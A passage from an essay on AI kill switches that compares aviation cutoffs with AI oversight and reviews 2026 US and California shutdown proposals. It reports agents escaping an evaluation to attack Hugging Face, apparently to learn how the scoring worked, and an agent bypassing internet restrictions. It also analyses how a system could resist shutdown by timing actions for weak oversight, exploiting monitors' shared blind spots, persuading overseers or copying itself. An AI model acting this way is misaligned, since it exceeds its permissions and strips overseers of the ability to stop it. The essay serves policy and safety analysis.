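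Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version on the X-62A that blends the two controllers instead of switching between them. It simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then calculates

λ = e^(−βh), and command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

If h is zero or negative, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early the backup begins to take over. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup commands 20 away from it, the aircraft receives a command of about 18 degrees per second towards the boundary when λ is 0.37. As h approaches zero, the command changes to 20 degrees per second away from the boundary.

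In September 2024, the system completed 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot took the place of a learned agent and deliberately tried to break the limits. The system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and away from prohibited airspace in others, though one test ended when the pilot took over and disengaged the system. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

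Singletary and colleagues count all the tests as successes and describe the protection as a formal guarantee, but they acknowledge that it depends on the model. Their model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes an angle of attack of zero. These simplifications may be good enough for a level turn in clear air, but the model would be useless for an aircraft like Air France 447, whose angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. Some of the tests also involved rapid losses of speed, which the system was not designed to prevent.

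False sensor readings can also trigger the backup when nothing is wrong, as happened with the stall protection on Qantas flight 72. A verified response is still dangerous if it starts for the wrong reason, so the monitor's sensors need as much care as its software.

Checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Before the complex controller acts, the system checks that a safe course will still be available afterwards. If not, it follows the last course that passed the check. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Checking during operation makes more kinds of fallback usable, but the safety argument then depends on the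 checker.

### What regulators ask of the human fallback

European guidance increasingly treats the human's ability to take over as something a manufacturer must justify. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes alerting, override and recovery in the human role, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The crew of Air France 447 had working controls and the authority to fly the aircraft, so the question in their case would be whether the role expected of them was realistic.

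EASA's guidance distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, but leave reinforcement learning for later.

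A draft concept paper from June 2026 extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3, and considers operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The agency had earlier divided Level 3 systems by whether a human can override them. EASA's Guillaume Soudain explained in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that systems a human cannot override would require extremely powerful safety and security analyses. These documents are proposals and guidance, not yet a settled European rule on overriding learned controllers.

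The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The autopilot rule for large aeroplanes already applies regardless of how the autopilot computes its commands, so a learned autopilot would need the same quick disengagement control as a conventional one. However, the rule does not cover whether pilots who rarely fly by hand could take over from it.

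### When no pilot can take over

Emergency autoland is for flights where the only pilot is incapacitated. Garmin's version starts when a passenger presses a button, or by itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops the engine.

A pilot who recovers can cancel the landing with the autopilot disconnect. The button is dangerous for a passenger who cannot fly, because pressing it turns off a working system and leaves nobody to fly the plane. The designers still have a good reason to keep it, since the system may have activated by mistake and cannot reliably detect who is in the seat. They can make the passenger less likely to press it by accident, for example by showing clear instructions on the display. The automation is already the backup for the pilot, and there may be no other backup if it fails.

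A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket or uncrewed aircraft that can no longer fly safely. Depending on the vehicle, it may stop the engines, force the vehicle down or destroy it. An operator on the ground can send the command, and some rockets carry a separate computer that issues it automatically. The operator accepts the loss of the vehicle to protect people elsewhere.

No pilot can recover the vehicle after this cutoff, and the result is predictable and acceptable only because operators control the area below. If the engines stop over an empty stretch of sea, the debris may harm nobody, but over a city, stopping them may only change where the vehicle hits. Operators therefore keep people out of the area where debris could fall and terminate the flight before the vehicle leaves that area.

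### When "off" is the better choice

Switching a system off is the safe choice when the fallback can handle the situation from the exact state the system leaves it in. A safety pilot high above a test range, in daylight and ready to take over, meets this condition. The crew of Ethiopian 302 could not turn the trim wheel by hand, so they faced a serious risk whether they cut the trim motor or left it on.

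Designers can improve the fallback in advance by training pilots for sudden failures, showing them what has failed, and keeping the automation away from states a human could not recover from. Runtime assurance already does something similar when it checks whether the backup can still work. For a human fallback, the monitor would need a realistic estimate of how quickly and how well a pilot could take over. That estimate is much harder to calculate than the radius of a turn, and it changes with fatigue, practice and workload.

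The state of the fallback also matters when a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the manoeuvre example, the agent that was certain of its objective gained 2 by flying in a way the pilot could not judge. It could gain the same 2 with a plan she understood if it first flew into a narrow valley where taking over would be worth −30 or less. Her button would still work, but she would have no good reason to press it.

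## When an outside cutoff stops being enough

A working switch and a sound fallback are only part of what an outside cutoff needs. It prevents harm if five conditions hold together:

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. They notice while there is still time to act.
3. They judge correctly whether to stop the system.
4. The switch reaches everything that has to stop.
5. The fallback copes with the situation afterwards.

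Suppose each of the five conditions holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold together 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the time, so the cutoff fails in nearly one emergency in four, even though no single condition looks unreliable. For the cutoff to work 95 percent of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99 percent of the time.

### How failures can coincide

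The figure of 77 percent assumes independent failures, but real failures often share a cause. People watching a system at four in the morning may be slow to notice a fault and also more likely to misjudge it. Suppose one night in ten is badly staffed, and every condition suffers:

| | Each condition holds | All five hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary nights in ten | 99% | 95% |
| One badly staffed night in ten | 59% | 7% |
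| Average over all nights | 95% | 86% |

A fault that arises on a random night meets a working cutoff 86 percent of the time. This is higher than 77 percent because the failures tend to fall on the same few nights. But a system that can predict its overseers, and has a reason to avoid being stopped, could wait for a badly staffed night, when the cutoff works only 7 percent of the time. The operators' records would still show each condition being met 95 percent of the time.

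Such a system could choose among plans in the same way. One plan may be hard to notice, look harmless to anyone who notices it, and run partly on machines the switch doesn't reach.

Backup monitors lose the most value when a system can predict what they will miss. If two monitors each miss 5 percent of faults independently, both miss only one fault in 400. But if the system deliberately does something it has worked out that both will miss, the second monitor adds nothing. Aircraft designers guard against shared faults by separating wiring and power supplies. It is much harder to make two people independent when both rely on the system's own account of its work.

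### Noticing the fault

An autopilot does a narrow job, so a few instruments reveal most of what can go wrong. A pilot can, for example, compare the altitude on the display with the altitude she set. Even so, the captain of Aeroflot 593 noticed nothing until the aircraft shook. An AI agent that writes programs, searches the web and sends messages has no comparable reading to check, so somebody has to find out what it did and then decide whether it should have.

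In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) says the agents had escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

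OpenAI was running the evaluation and could presumably have stopped it at any time during those three days, but it did not connect the attack with its agents until a week after the attack had ended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. That motive has nothing to do with avoiding shutdown, so the cutoff failed at the first condition without the agents resisting it.

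As a result, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In November, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The incident was not unique. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It is a press release written to argue for new powers, and it doesn't list the cases.

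### Acting in time

Aviation deals with slow humans partly by limiting what an autopilot can do before a pilot has time to respond.

Software agents can take many actions in the time it takes a person to react. Suppose each of 1,200 agents takes one action every ten seconds (an invented rate). Together they take 7,200 actions a minute, or 72,000 during a ten-minute discussion about whether to stop them. A person can't review these as they happen. An overseer who recognises the problem at once and has a switch that works instantly may still be too late if an early action was irreversible.

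Designers can borrow aviation's solution by slowing agents down or making them wait for approval before any irreversible step. Both measures make the product less useful, so they face the same pressure that led to the removal of the A300's trim warning. A company that markets its agents as fast has a strong reason to raise the speed limit.

### Judging whether to stop

A pilot who disconnects an autopilot by mistake can usually engage it again a few seconds later. She is also on board, so her own safety depends on stopping it when something is wrong. The people in charge of an AI system may lose much more by shutting it off.

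Hall interviewed several specialists about this in September 2026 for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Russell's group at Berkeley, pointed out that people would have to decide when to use the switch, perhaps before they had all the information. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought companies would have little incentive to use it even if it were trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and weaken their competitive position.

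Independent auditors could make the judgement less self-interested, but they have incentives too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, because they want to keep working with them. The state's expert report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

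Deciding whether to stop a system becomes harder as people depend on it more. Suppose stopping it does 1 unit of harm, and prevents 100 units if the alarm is genuine. Stopping is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the alarm is genuine. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the system and stopping it does 50 units of harm, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Collecting the extra evidence takes time, so dependence also makes it harder to act early. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a version of this worry, that government shutdown orders could interrupt businesses that run on the models.

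An autopilot doesn't try to influence the decision to disconnect it. A system that is good at influencing people could give reassuring explanations, and overseers often have little else to go on. It could also make itself indispensable, which would make stopping it more disruptive, without saying anything false. From the outside, that would look the same as a successful product. This is the fall in propensity that Clark describes, in which people keep a working switch but stop using it.

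There is little direct evidence that current systems influence people in order to avoid being stopped. In the stop-request tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that could verify a request seldom failed to comply. This gives some confidence in current systems, but the tests measured what a model did after somebody had decided to stop it, so they would have missed a model that prevented the request by influencing that decision.

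### Reaching everything that has to stop

An airliner's autopilot runs on a few computers inside one aircraft. Even there, the disconnect button doesn't shut off everything, as the crew of Qantas 72 discovered. An AI model can run as thousands of copies in several data centres, and customers may have built it into their own software.

If a company controls the servers, stopping a model can still be simple. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. He also said that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. OpenAI's conduct in September supports him. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).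 OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, although the Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents.

This is good evidence that cutoffs still work on some of the most advanced systems. OpenAI found the problem and ended the run, with no report that the agent interfered. But the conditions were favourable, because the run was OpenAI's own. The company lost time and money by stopping it, but didn't cut off a hospital or a bank.

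Vermeer calls stopping a system everywhere "an almost impossible thing to do". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why. It divides the places where a switch could act into levels, from chips and data centres to networks and the software through which a model takes actions. At each level, someone other than the model's developer may have technical control of the switch. Each level also allows narrow and broad measures, and the broader ones stop more of the system but disrupt more unrelated activity. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

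The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only have to cut off that customer's access. If an agent has escaped without the company's knowledge, stopping it may take several broad measures by organisations that have never worked together. A pilot can press the autopilot disconnect button without investigating first, but people responding to an AI incident have more to work out. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, before anyone can issue a useful order, they need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. They also have to decide how to check that the measure worked.

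Nitzberg suggests building the cutoff into the chips. Each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, so nobody would have to find a chip to stop it. Autopilot servos that need a current to stay coupled to the controls work on the same principle. But a fault in the signal could shut down every chip that relied on it, including those doing essential work. The cutoff also wouldn't affect chips without the feature.

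Most of these measures don't work on open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can shut off every copy. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes officials and company leaders debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which are quickly catching up with the leading American models. If they catch up, a mandatory switch at a few large companies will cover a smaller share of the most capable systems.

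### Limits that need no resistance

Most of these limits don't require a system that wants to stay on. Speed, spread and dependence can each defeat a cutoff on a system with no shutdown incentive at all, while other failures happen only if a system works against its overseers:

| Condition | Can fail without resistance because | Can fail through resistance because |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The system does too many kinds of thing for people to follow | The system hides its actions from monitors |
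| Time | The system acts faster than people can respond | The system waits until its overseers are slow |
| Judgement | People depend on the system and hesitate | The system persuades people not to stop it |
| Reach | Companies and customers run many copies | The system copies itself to other machines |

Speed, spread and dependence call for different remedies than resistance does. Engineers can treat the first three much as aviation does, by limiting what the system may do before a person can respond, keeping a list of where it runs, and practising fallbacks. These measures keep working once they are in place because nothing is searching for a way around them. A system that resists might search for one, and each improvement to the cutoff would then change where it looked. Removing its reason to look would require changing its objective or training.

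The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for failures without resistance than for resistance. The Hugging Face attack caused harm outside the laboratory, and its three-day duration can be explained without assuming an incentive to resist shutdown. The evidence for resistance comes mostly from experiments in which researchers staged the shutdown. Treating resistance as a distant problem would still be unwise, because the growing ability that makes agents fast and widely used also makes them better at predicting people.

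### What lawmakers have proposed

American lawmakers had begun to propose mandatory kill switches by the summer of 2026:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who decides to stop a system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Large developers must be able to suspend or shut down their systems | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Introduced on 23 July; still in committee in mid-September |
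| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Developers of advanced systems must install a kill switch | The company | One senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |
| California's executive order of 18 September | No switch yet; experts had to recommend changes to state law | State officials, if legislators adopt the recommendations | Recommendations published in November; not binding |

Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the House bill, co-sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, three days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies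 would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely.

The secretary could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A company could appeal, but would have to comply during the appeal. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

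The bill partly accounts for speed and dependence. The secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to a backup system or an earlier version. They would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

However, the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill describes one form of testing as happening in a controlled environment, but a company could argue that the whole evaluation was a test. Lawmakers cited the incident in support of the draft, but the draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its agents, which may explain why it fits the incident so poorly.

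WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had only a few days left in September before a break until after the midterm elections. In November, CSET still listed the bill among proposals. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. WLRN also describes a rival House bill, the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before any harm had occurred.

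In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected because an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The objection blocked only the shortcut, so the bill could in principle still go through the usual process.

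In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had all criticised the bill (Jackson, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, 2025). In September 2026 Newsom issued an order asking experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, including a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep checking.

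The resulting report proposes that developers of large systems show that they can shut those systems down. It also proposes letting state officials order a stop if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would take effect at once, while courts reviewed it, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The legislature would have to create this power, which the state does not have today. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

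Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

### A minimum that can promise too much

The arithmetic of the five conditions supports both sides of the debate over these laws. If no switch can stop the system, the fourth condition never holds and the chance of success is zero, however good the monitoring is, so a tested switch is a reasonable minimum. Kennedy defends his bill in roughly these terms, as imperfect but necessary, in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

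A legal duty could also improve the judgement. Companies have reasons to hesitate, and the California power is meant for cases where they refuse to act. Kennedy's bill leaves the decision with the companies, so it would do less to address the incentives that worry Vermeer. Any of these laws might at least push companies to decide in advance who will act and how. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

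Critics object that the name "kill switch" suggests a single switch could solve the problem. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls this reductive because the technologies are so interconnected. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Governor Newsom as saying that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". A government that passed a kill-switch law might also feel less need to deal with anything else.

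The size of the benefit depends on which condition is weakest. If each of the five holds 95 percent of the time, a law that made the switch's reach perfect would raise the chance of success from 77 to 81 percent. Suppose instead that the first condition, somebody noticing a dangerous fault in time, holds only 50 percent of the time and the others stay at 95. The chance of success is then 41 percent, and perfect reach would raise it only to 43. Improving the first condition to 80 percent instead would raise it to 65.

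The Hugging Face attack suggests that noticing a problem is currently the weaker of the two conditions, so the less famous parts of the California report are more valuable than the switch. The report recommends ongoing independent tests of models, protection for contractors and former employees who report problems, and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents. The shorter deadline can help only after a company knows an incident has occurred.
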